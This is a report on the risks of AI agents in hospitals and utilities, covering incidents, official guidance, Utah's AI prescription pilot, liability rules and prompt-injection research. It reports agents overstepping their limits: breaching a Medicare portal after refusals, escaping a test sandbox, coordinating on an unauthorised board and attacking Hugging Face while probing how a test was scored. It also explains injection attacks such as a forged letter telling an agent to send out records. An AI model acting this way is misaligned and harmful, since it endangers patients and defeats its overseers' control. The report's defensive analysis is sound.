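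The delay would matter much more for an agent whose actions affect patients. In the hypothetical renewal service, a fault affecting one drug caused 12 wrong renewals a day. If the hospital group relied on its vendor to find the fault, and the vendor took 83 days to report it, the agent would have made 996 wrong renewals by then. The group would do better to run its own checks and to give vendors a contact who can stop the agent at any hour, because the agent would keep making wrong renewals while a warning sat in a shared inbox over a weekend.

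Australian agencies did not detect the agent themselves, and the public still doesn't know why. The government commissioned a rapid review in September and accepted all 18 of its recommendations on 10 November, but it published neither the findings nor the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia was among the agencies that took part, so it helped examine its own failure. The recommendations include considering mandatory reporting by AI companies and a possible criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by a model. The recommendation most relevant to design is to shut down or separate systems that do not need an internet connection, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which the site compiled from other outlets' reports with the help of AI.

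### Probes of health data sites and the Hugging Face breach

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported that AI agents had probed health data sites. It found no evidence that the agents succeeded against the public data sources, but cautioned that its data are incomplete. The finding is mildly reassuring, though Transluce could have missed a successful attempt. Site owners are better placed to check, provided that they log the requests their servers receive and someone reads the logs. In the Medicare case, the company that ran the agent gave the first warning.

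The breach that led OpenAI to review its past runs took place on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' maximum ability in cyberattacks and had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such work, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026). The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and, in pursuit of their test objective, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.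 Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. A test environment with no route to the internet would have prevented the breach. The case suggests that one mistake in isolating agents can release hundreds of them at once, but it is poor evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would break into anything, because OpenAI had asked these agents to attack computers and removed their usual restraints.

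### The meeting bot in Ontario

A less dramatic incident at a hospital in Ontario, Canada, did expose patients' information. In 2024, physicians there discussed their patients in an online meeting. A physician who had left the hospital was still on the list of invitees, and his meeting bot, software that joins online meetings and writes up what people say, found the invitation in his calendar and joined in his place. It then emailed a summary with information on seven patients to all 65 people on the list, including others who no longer worked at the hospital. Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner described the case in a letter to the hospital.

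The bot had access to a calendar, and an old invitation let it hear a confidential discussion without a password to the hospital's records. The hospital found out quickly because the bot also sent the summary to hospital staff. If the bot had sent it only to its owner, fewer people would have received the information, but the hospital might never have learned about the recording.

Several ordinary measures would have prevented the disclosure. The hospital could have removed the physician from the invitation when he left, or required the host to admit each participant by name. The software's maker could have had the software send summaries only to its user by default. None of these measures requires a better AI model. The bot may have transcribed the discussion perfectly, and a more accurate summary would have made the disclosure worse.

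The bot is also a borderline agent. It probably joined the meeting and sent the email because of fixed settings, while the AI model only wrote the text. The difference hardly matters to the hospital, since nobody there had decided that the software should attend. A hospital looking for risky software should therefore not limit its search to products that vendors call agents.

### Agents a service deploys and agents that arrive from outside

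A service that deploys its own agent can choose its tasks, set its permissions and stop it. If someone else runs the agent, the service can only control what the agent can reach, such as a public website, a shared inbox or an invitation to a meeting. It also can't see the agent's instructions, so it may be unable to tell a research task from an attack. The Ontario bot combined the two situations, because it was an outsider's software using an invitation that the hospital had issued.

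Outside agents change which systems need protection. OpenAI's agent went to an old website of health statistics because it needed one number, while an attacker who wants money would have little reason to spend time there. Kwon called the breach "not super sophisticated", and Marles said that the information had not been behind "a particularly high fence". Many hospitals and utilities have similar websites that they have neglected because the contents are dull. A grid company, for example, might publish its daily electricity demand from a server that also holds maintenance files. An agent researching energy prices could reach that server even if nobody had chosen the company as a target. The company would be safest publishing a copy of the figures from a server that holds nothing else and has no connection to the control room.

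None of the incidents above began with an agent that a hospital or utility had deployed for its own work. A hospital or utility that did deploy one would be most like OpenAI in the Medicare case, because OpenAI ran the agent, gave it internet access and had to answer for what it did. Suppose the hypothetical renewal agent needs a patient's potassium result from a test done at a clinic whose records it isn't allowed to open. A well-behaved agent would pass the request to a nurse, but one that behaved like OpenAI's might try another tool, another account or the clinic's website.

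The hospital group can reduce this risk by narrowing the agent's permissions and by monitoring how often its requests are refused. In the Medicare case, the portal had refused requests before the agent gained access. Ordinary software around the renewal agent could count refusals from tools and websites during a task, stop the task after the third and alert a member of staff. Some alerts would have harmless causes, such as an expired password. But an agent that handles routine renewals should rarely be refused three times for one patient, so staff would probably have few alerts to read.

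### Limits of the incident record

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent injuring a patient or causing an outage at a hospital or utility, although some warnings about agents read as if such cases were common. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that agents are safe, because most services have not used them for long and agents that only draft text have few chances to injure anyone. A wrong prescription may also look like a clinician's mistake, and investigators would find the agent's part in it only if the record showed which entries the agent had made.

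These incidents aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, because nobody publishes how many times agents completed their tasks without trouble. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, but those were training and evaluation runs, some without the usual safeguards, so they can't be used to estimate how often a renewal agent with limited tools would exceed its permissions. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, told the October inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites. This doesn't establish that Anthropic's models are safer, because the two companies may have given their agents different tasks and internet access, and may have searched their logs differently.

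Companies also disclose incidents unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they decide for themselves whether to report a breach by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The company discussed this publicly only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI had classed the wiki episode as misalignment, its term for unintended behaviour by a model, but treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident with an established response procedure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. How a company classifies an incident can therefore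 affect whether outsiders hear about it.

OpenAI appears in most of these incidents partly because it looked for them and, eventually, reported them. A vendor with no reported incidents may have safer agents, or it may never have searched its logs. A hospital choosing between vendors should ask each one how many runs it has reviewed, what it looked for and how soon it told the affected organisations. The hospital can also keep its own record from the first day of a trial, counting the renewals that go right as well as those that go wrong.

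## Deciding which tasks an agent may be given

Choosing an agent's tasks is the strongest control a hospital or utility has, because an agent with no connection to the ordering tool cannot place an order, however badly it misbehaves. The choice also has to come early, since nobody can set an agent's permissions or design its tests without knowing what it is for.

### A procedure for sorting tasks

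"Handle medication renewals" is too broad to judge as one task. It includes searching the chart, preparing a prescription, signing it and sending it to the pharmacy. Each step uses a different tool and can do a different amount of harm, so the owner can ask four questions about each one.

1. Could a fixed program do this step, or could the organisation drop it?
2. What is the worst harm that a wrong action could plausibly cause?
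3. Could someone reverse the effect on the patient or the equipment, as well as the entry in the computer?
4. Would staff notice and correct a wrong action before it did harm?

Both government guides suggest considering simpler alternatives first. CISA advises utilities to check whether an established technology would meet the need before trying AI, and ASD's ACSC suggests that organisations consider removing low-value processes altogether.

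Staff can prevent the harm from a wrong action if *d* + *c* < *h*, where *h* is the time between the action and the harm, *d* is the time until someone notices the mistake, and *c* is the time needed to correct it. Suppose patients collect their tablets 48 hours after a renewal, a pharmacist reviews all of the previous day's renewals every morning, and a call to cancel one takes an hour. Then *d* + *c* is at most 25 hours, which leaves almost a day to spare. If the pharmacist reviews only 20 of 400 renewals, she will miss most isolated errors, and an error may go unnoticed until a patient falls ill. For a circuit breaker, *h* can be less than a second, which is too short for a later review to prevent the harm.

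The answers lead to one of four results. If a fixed program can do the step, the organisation uses one. If the worst harm is minor and staff could reverse it in time, the agent may act alone. If the harm could be serious but a person has the time and information to check a proposal first, the agent prepares the action and the person decides. If there is no time for such a check, the organisation does not use an agent for the task. The table applies the procedure to ten tasks, with illustrative ratings.

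| Task | Worst plausible harm | Reversible? | Time to correct | Would a fixed program do? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hospital* | | | | | |
| Draft a letter explaining a clinic visit | Patient follows wrong advice | Yes, before sending | Hours | No | Agent drafts, clinician sends |
| Move a routine check-up | Delayed visit | Yes | Days | Partly | Agent alone |
| Remind patients about overdue blood tests | Missed test | Yes | Weeks | Yes | Fixed program |
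| Renew a blood-pressure drug | Kidney injury or a fall | Only before the patient takes it | About a day | In simple cases | Agent prepares, prescriber signs |
| Change the rate of a heart-drug infusion | Death | No | Minutes or less | No | No agent |
| *Utility* | | | | | |
| Group old maintenance reports by type of fault | Misleading summary | Yes | Weeks | Partly | Agent alone |
| Draft a notice of a planned outage | Customer with medical equipment is unprepared | Yes, before sending | Days | Partly | Agent drafts, employee sends |
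| Warn that a transformer is overheating | Fire | No | Minutes | Yes | Fixed program |
| Propose a switching sequence | Injured crew or an outage | Only before an operator carries it out | Minutes | In common cases | Agent prepares, operator decides |
| Open a breaker | Widespread outage | Not always | Under a second | Yes, after a fault | No agent |

The owner should judge a step by the most harmful action the tool allows, because an attacker or a model error could trigger that action. An agent can safely move a check-up on its own only if its tool can move nothing else. If the tool could also cancel an urgent cancer referral, the agent should not act alone. The harm also depends on how many people an action affects. A wrong outage notice sent to one customer is a nuisance, but sending it to every customer could leave many people unprepared.

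The table still allows some automation, such as the protective relays that already open breakers after a fault without waiting for a person. These relays follow a fixed rule that engineers can test in full, while a language model could make a mistake that nobody has time to catch.

A guide from ASD's ACSC recommends a similar classification of actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The procedure here leaves out likelihood because a new agent has no track record, and an optimistic guess could justify almost any task. Once a trial has produced real counts, the owner can use them to reconsider a result. The guide also advises that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

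### The two government guides

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a guide that covers LLM-based agents in any organisation. It groups the agents' risks into five kinds and illustrates each with a scenario.

| Kind of risk | What goes wrong | Scenario in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs | An attacker uses a procurement agent's broad rights to change contracts |
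| Design and configuration | Builders connect or set up the parts insecurely | A support agent relies on permissions it checked only at start-up, so an attacker who controls an add-on can reach customers' accounts |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in ways its owners did not expect or want | An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and tidy the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs |
| Structure | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system is overloaded, then accept one another's false output |
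| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate logs do not show which one made the mistake |

These kinds of risk overlap, but distinguishing them helps an owner see what a single test would miss. For example, the Medicare portal breach was mainly a behaviour risk, so a hospital that had checked only for deceptive messages would not have been ready for it.

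The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. In the same guide, they recommend starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks and widening access in stages. They also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never proposed any. The advice is therefore easier to follow as a starting rule than as a permanent ban. Read literally, it would rule out the hypothetical renewal agent even if it only drafted prescriptions, because a medication list is sensitive. The agencies don't define "low-risk", so each organisation needs its own way of sorting tasks.

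CISA and its partners wrote the December 2025 guide for operational technology. It covers older machine-learning models as well as LLMs and agents, and it has four principles:

- Understand AI, including its particular risks, and train staff so that they keep their manual skills.
- Consider whether AI suits the task, who will hold the plant's data and what the vendor has built into its products.
- Set up governance, with clear responsibilities, testing away from live equipment and regular audits.
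- Build in human oversight and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

The agencies' guide states that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT environments, because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and a model can produce a plausible but false answer. The agencies also advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can grow before operators know about it.

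It is less clear which decisions count as safety decisions. Declaring a line dead so that a crew can touch it clearly does, while forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand does not. The hypothetical grid agent's proposals could fall into either group. A switching sequence that moves load between two healthy lines mainly affects reliability, but one that closes a breaker onto a line under repair could kill someone. The utility could let the agent propose both, as long as operators confirm the crew's position through their usual procedure and never rely on the agent for this information.

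CISA also gives a fictional business case that shows how specific an owner's targets should be. In it, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and sets targets in advance, including 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. A utility could do the same for a grid agent by deciding how many minutes a switching plan should save and how many unsafe proposals would end the trial. Without such targets, its managers may find it hard to admit that an expensive project has failed.

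Neither guide is law. CISA states that following its guide is voluntary, and ASD's ACSC states that its guide is not legal advice. The guides may still matter after an accident, because a court or insurer could ask why an organisation ignored well-known official advice.

### The case for wider autonomy

Supporters of wider autonomy argue that critics compare agents with an ideal service that many patients never receive. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes this argument about prescription renewals. In ordinary primary care, a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results. Most US states let pharmacists extend some prescriptions when they can't reach the prescriber, and in Utah pharmacists can do so from the pharmacy's own record. The office concludes that requiring an AI service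 to have the full health record would hold it to a standard that several existing services do not meet.

Some patients have no regular service to compare an agent with. About 22% of Utah adults lack a primary care provider, and a new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. An agent could answer in minutes, at night and in several languages. The memorandum also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That figure shows how much medicines matter, but it is little evidence of the benefit of faster renewals, which would not help people who stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

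A person's approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks if they approve hundreds of an agent's proposals a day. Requiring a physician's approval then adds cost and delay without catching many errors.

There is little direct evidence that agents can renew prescriptions well. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's first programme, told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. One of its founders called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The company reviewed the cases itself, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the AI reached the same diagnosis as the clinicians in only four out of five. Urgent care also differs from renewing prescriptions, because treating a sore throat means deciding about today's symptoms, while a renewal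 depends on what has changed over months or years.

For utilities, the case for autonomy is strongest for tools narrower than agents, such as the small pre-trained models that CISA describes for local controllers. Engineers can test a model with a few numerical inputs much more thoroughly than an LLM that reads free text. Fast equipment may well benefit from more AI, but that doesn't justify connecting a language model to it.

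### Utah's programme for AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing autonomy for an AI agent in medical care. A 2024 state law lets its AI office suspend particular rules for companies that test AI under supervision. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, Doctronic's agent renews existing prescriptions for residents who ask online. The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

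A patient confirms her identity on Doctronic's website. Doctronic's agent then checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, asks about her health and medicines, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a physician. The agent may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for long-term conditions, but it may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances.

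The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of oversight for AI prescription renewals. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In phase three, physicians check only a random sample. Accounts differ on when the first phase ends. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives a threshold of 250 patients, followed by 1,000 with later review, while Becker's Hospital Review gives 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The difference matters because physicians would learn almost nothing about blood thinner renewals from checking a few hundred for blood pressure drugs.

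After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, although the state considered harm to typical users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had left most measurements of benefit for later phases.

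The absence of serious incidents is only modestly reassuring. If 250 renewals pass without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/250, or 1.2%, by a standard statistical rule. Physicians also approved every renewal, so the record shows how the agent and the physicians performed together.

The agreement figures from the first five months are more informative. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. At the invented hospital group, the same rates would mean 288 recommended renewals a day and about 26 disagreements. If every disagreement were an error by the agent, it would make errors on 6.5% of all requests, 13 times the 0.5% assumed earlier. The true error rate is probably lower, since physicians also disagree with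 each other and some disagreements carried no risk. But the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has started an independent review, which should provide better evidence.

Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the programme's immediate suspension in April. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice a side effect or stop a drug that no longer helps, and complained that it had learned of the programme only after the launch. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day that practising medical specialists had reviewed the plan beforehand. It refused to suspend the programme because a physician was still checking every decision. That answers the board's objection only for phase one. The objection is strongest for phase three, when most patients will get their medicine without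 a physician's review.

The two sides also disagree about information. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but lacks the laboratory results, diagnoses and notes in an EHR. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded in its memorandum that such history matters most in long-term illness. It still recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring it, partly because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list evidently still included some of these medicines, because the same memorandum proposed requiring current laboratory results for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

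The hypothetical renewal agent can read full charts and may have access to far more of them than it needs. Limiting it to the charts of patients who write in would keep most of the clinical benefit.

The state kept the programme and dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In October 2026 it announced three more pilots, including one in which Nolla Health lets AI write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. A physician approves the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, reviews the next 400 patients' weekly, and then checks at least 10% each month. Nolla met with the medical board before the pilot started, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

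The sorting procedure would rate a new prescription for most acne creams as safer than a 90-day renewal of a blood thinner, even though a new prescription is legally the bigger step. The usual side effects of acne creams are redness and peeling, which patients notice themselves. Utah's list of permitted drugs is a better guide to risk than whether a prescription is new or a renewal, and a hospital could likewise begin with drugs whose worst effects are mild and obvious.

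### Rules that bind hospitals and utilities now

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to AI agents that read patient records. Hospitals must assess the security risks to those records, control and log access, and limit staff to the information their roles require. A vendor that handles the records for a hospital must sign a contract accepting many of the same duties. The rules concern employees and contractors and predate LLMs, so each hospital has to work out what information an agent's role requires.

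An agent may also be a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). US law exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can independently review the basis for its advice. A renewal agent that shows a prescriber its reasons may qualify, but one that sends prescriptions on its own would have a much weaker claim. The FDA has not enforced this distinction in Utah. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts believe Doctronic is already doing something the FDA regulates. A hospital elsewhere should not treat the FDA's inaction as an exemption, and it has no state agreement to protect it from local licensing laws.

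The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory security standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. They cover computers whose failure or misuse could affect the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes, and other equipment on the same protected network. An agent running inside the control centre would therefore have to meet rules on access, software changes and monitoring. A separate NERC standard requires certified people in real-time operating positions, so an agent probably could not lawfully replace an operator. These standards mostly do not apply to small utilities that only distribute power locally.

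The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. A grid agent that warns of dangerous overloads could be a safety component, while one that only suggests cheaper generation may not be. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system for human oversight, and the utility must keep its logs and assign competent people to supervise it. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

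The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states apply through national laws, already requires many energy, water and health organisations to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers. It also makes senior management responsible for approving their security measures.

None of these laws was written specifically for agents. The AI Act comes closest, since its definition of AI includes systems with varying degrees of autonomy, but lawmakers drafted most of it before companies sold LLM agents widely. Technical standards are also at an early stage. CISA notes that international AI standards mostly suit office IT rather than industrial equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary, general AI Risk Management Framework, and in early 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. The initiative's early work includes concept papers and requests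 for comment on agents' security and identity. These documents are useful for planning, but a vendor cannot yet cite them as proof that an agent is safe.

### Duties to report incidents

Several laws require organisations to report incidents, with very different triggers and deadlines.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Hospitals and insurers | Breach of health information | At most 60 days to tell patients |
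| FDA device rules | Manufacturers and hospitals | Death or serious injury that a device may have caused | Generally 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals |
| NERC security standards | Grid owners and operators | Reportable cyber incident | One hour after they identify it as reportable |
| NIS2 | Covered EU organisations | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
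| EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | Mainly providers | Serious harm or disruption | Generally 15 days, less for deaths and disrupted infrastructure |

An agent could renew a prescription incorrectly without triggering any of these rules. HIPAA's breach rule does not apply if the agent prescribes the wrong dose but leaks no patient data, and the FDA's rule does not apply if the agent is not a medical device. Some states require hospitals to report serious medical errors, but an error that a pharmacist catches in time may never be reported outside the hospital. Near misses like this are valuable because they reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. A hospital can close part of this gap through its contract with the vendor, for example by requiring the vendor to report any suspected fault within 24 hours, even if nobody has been harmed.

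### Who answers for harm

Responsibility usually falls first on whoever is closest to the patient or the equipment. If a prescriber signs an incorrect prescription renewal prepared by the hypothetical agent, she and the hospital may face a malpractice claim. If the agent sends the renewal without a prescriber's approval, there is no individual decision to examine, and the claim is more likely to concern the hospital's choice to allow this and its supervision of the agent. The hospital might then seek compensation from the vendor for a defective product or breach of contract. The company that developed the underlying model is even further removed from the injury, and a claimant would have to connect the injury to a fault in the model rather than in the tools or instructions around it.

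Contracts can shift these costs in ways that patients do not expect. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its AI to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But its public terms said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If such terms block an injured patient's claim, the insurance is of little use to her. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions.

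A clinician's name on a prescription doesn't settle who is responsible for it. HealthDay reports that Nolla's prescriptions carry a clinician's name even when no person wrote them. A clinician could therefore be held responsible for decisions they never saw.

European law is making the duties of software companies clearer. The EU's revised product liability directive explicitly counts software as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But under the AI Act, a utility that turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one takes on the duties of a provider. A grid company that connects an ordinary chatbot model to its control room could therefore take on obligations it had expected the model's developer to carry.

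Before deployment, the owner should write down who may change the model, who must warn whom about a fault, who can switch the agent off and who pays if it causes harm. CISA recommends contracts that disclose a product's AI features and let the operator control whether they are disabled. It also expects vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice. If a vendor refuses these terms for an agent that writes prescriptions, it is asking the hospital to accept a risk that the hospital cannot detect or stop.

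## Keeping outside text from steering the agent

Even an agent with a well-chosen task has to read text from outsiders, who can use it to change what the agent does. A hospital can decide how much influence this text has, but it cannot simply block it, because a renewal agent that ignored patients' messages and specialists' letters would be of little use.

### Why a language model cannot separate data from instructions

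An LLM receives all its text as a single stream of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. A developer can put labels around a letter from another clinic, but the labels are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give more weight to instructions in certain places, and it usually does, but nothing in the software forces it to. A sentence in the letter can therefore affect the next prediction just as a sentence from the hospital can.

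In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a website field such as a search box. Programmers can prevent this by fixing the command first and passing the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs it as a command. An LLM has no separate channel for outside text. David C concludes that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should treat an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may not suit an LLM.

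Attackers can reach the model in two ways. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) defines *direct prompt injection* as a user's own prompt changing the model's behaviour. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker puts the instruction in something the model will read later, such as a web page or a document. The hypothetical renewal agent faces both, since patients write to it directly and their charts contain letters from elsewhere.

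### From a letter to an unwanted action

Suppose a forged referral letter reaches the hospital by fax and contains an instruction to send the patient's medication list to an outside address. A clerk scans the letter into the chart alongside the hospital's own notes. When the patient asks for a prescription renewal weeks later, the agent's search tool returns the letter with her other documents, and the software around the model adds it to the model's input. The model follows the instruction and calls the messaging tool, which runs with the agent's permissions, so the forger needs no password. The clerk may have had no chance to notice the instruction. According to *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, attackers can hide instructions in invisible characters, a file's metadata or an image.

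Other documents can lead to an unwanted action in the same way.

| Text the agent reads | Who could write it | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Referral letter | Another clinic, or someone who imitates its letterhead | Send out private data or prepare the wrong dose |
| Patient message | The patient, or someone with her password | Renew a drug that a clinician has stopped |
| Equipment description | A manufacturer or contractor | Propose switching that overloads a transformer |
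| Alarm note | A maintenance worker, or someone using his account | Treat a real alarm as a known fault |

Storing a document in a trusted database doesn't make its contents trustworthy. An agent with long-term memory may also save an instruction from one document and retrieve it during a later task. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of large AI companies, warns that the agent may keep acting on corrupt information long after the document is gone.

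### Experiments with medical chatbots

Most medical experiments on prompt injection have tested chatbots that give advice. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers wrote 12 scenarios and ran each one on every model three times with an attack and three times without. In the attacked conversations, software added instructions to the patient's third message. Some were tailored to the patient's condition, while others cited invented studies or guidelines.

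By the fourth turn, 102 of the 108 attacks (94%) had produced the unsafe recommendation. The same kind of advice appeared in four of the 108 unaltered conversations. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the chatbot still gave the bad advice two turns later.

The successful attacks varied in how dangerous they were. Forty-five attacks tried to get the models to recommend red ginseng, and all 45 worked. The most alarming scenario tried to get them to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient with nausea. Anthropic's model refused all three times, while the other two recommended the drug in all six of their conversations. The researchers later refined the attack and tried this scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and it succeeded in 14 of 15 runs. With only five runs per model, even five successes are compatible with a true success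 rate of about 50%. The refined attack also required malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, which gives an attacker more control than sending a letter would.

Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, compared direct attacks with poisoned documents. Their benchmark has 9,697 items built from medical exam questions and research abstracts, most of them harmless or borderline questions for comparison. They ran 131 attacks on each of 13 open models, and an AI judge rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. Without added defences, direct attacks led to answers rated 3 or 4 between 64% and 98.5% of the time, depending on the model, and poisoned documents did so between 2% and 64% of the time. Counting answers rated 2 as well raises the range for poisoned documents to 53–92%. Models with special medical training were not safer as a group, and four of them had the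 highest rates of severe harm from poisoned documents.

The absolute rates are probably too high because the judge returned an unreadable verdict for 27% of the attacks, and the researchers counted all of these as unsafe. A different judge also ranked the models differently on poisoned documents. The benchmark always places the poisoned document in the model's input, so it doesn't measure how often a poisoned letter would arrive. The difference between the two kinds of attack is better supported and mildly encouraging for a hospital worried about letters. But neither study tested an agent that could prescribe a drug or send a record, so their success rates don't measure how often an attack would lead to a wrong prescription.

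### Experiments with agents that could act

Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, attacked an application that writes medical reports, some of which include a Covid-19 finding based on an X-ray. The application could search patients' records and call tools. In its original design, one agent had every tool and kept a single running conversation for all users, so one user's request could bring up another patient's report. Kearns divided the work among four agents, gave each only the data and tools it needed, and had the server assemble prompts instead of the user's computer. He also added a filter for suspicious text and used ordinary software to enforce a list of permitted tool calls.

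He made 500 attacks on the two designs, using five small commercial models and invented patients. Attacks that altered a user's request on its way to the server succeeded 59% of the time on the original design and were impossible on the new one. The success rate fell from 31% to 10% for attacks through retrieved X-ray notes, and from 42% to 25% for those through clinical text fields. The results look quite different when grouped by the attacker's goal.

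| Attacker's goal | Successes, original design | Successes, new design |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain records or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 | 3 of 70 |
| Make the agent use a tool | 7 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Replace the report with other text | 10 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Change the diagnosis through X-ray notes | 24 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Change the diagnosis through clinical text fields | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

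The new design worked well against attacks that needed an ability the agents no longer had. In six of the seven tool attacks that it stopped, the model still tried to make the call, but the software refused it. No attacker obtained a patient's record. But an attacker could change a diagnosis using only the abilities the report writer needed for its normal job, and the new design hardly affected attempts to do so through the clinical fields. Two attacks phrased as physicians' notes worked on all five models in both designs.

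The original design was unusually weak, so a hospital that starts with a better one should expect smaller gains. Kearns also devised and scored the attacks alone, and he sorted them by goal after seeing the results. Still, 22 successes out of 30 are hard to attribute to scoring. They matter for the renewal agent because changing a dose is part of its job, just as stating a diagnosis was part of the report writer's.

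Studies of simulated control rooms provide similar evidence. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested Claude models on requests to let solar plants export more power to a local grid, which can push the voltage above its safe limit. The agents often compared the estimated voltage with independent meter readings without being told to, but an injected note led them to approve unsafe requests. A gate outside the agent blocked nearly all of these approvals. In *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), attackers who sent a series of messages could sometimes make a team of AI operators lose a critical safety function in a simulated nuclear control room.

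### Filters and training

A filter examines text before the model receives it and rejects whatever resembles an attack. Simple filters look for known phrases, and more advanced ones use a second AI model. Developers can also train the main model to resist attacks by showing it many examples and rewarding it for continuing with its task. Filters and training both reduce the number of successful attacks, but neither guarantees that any given attack will fail.

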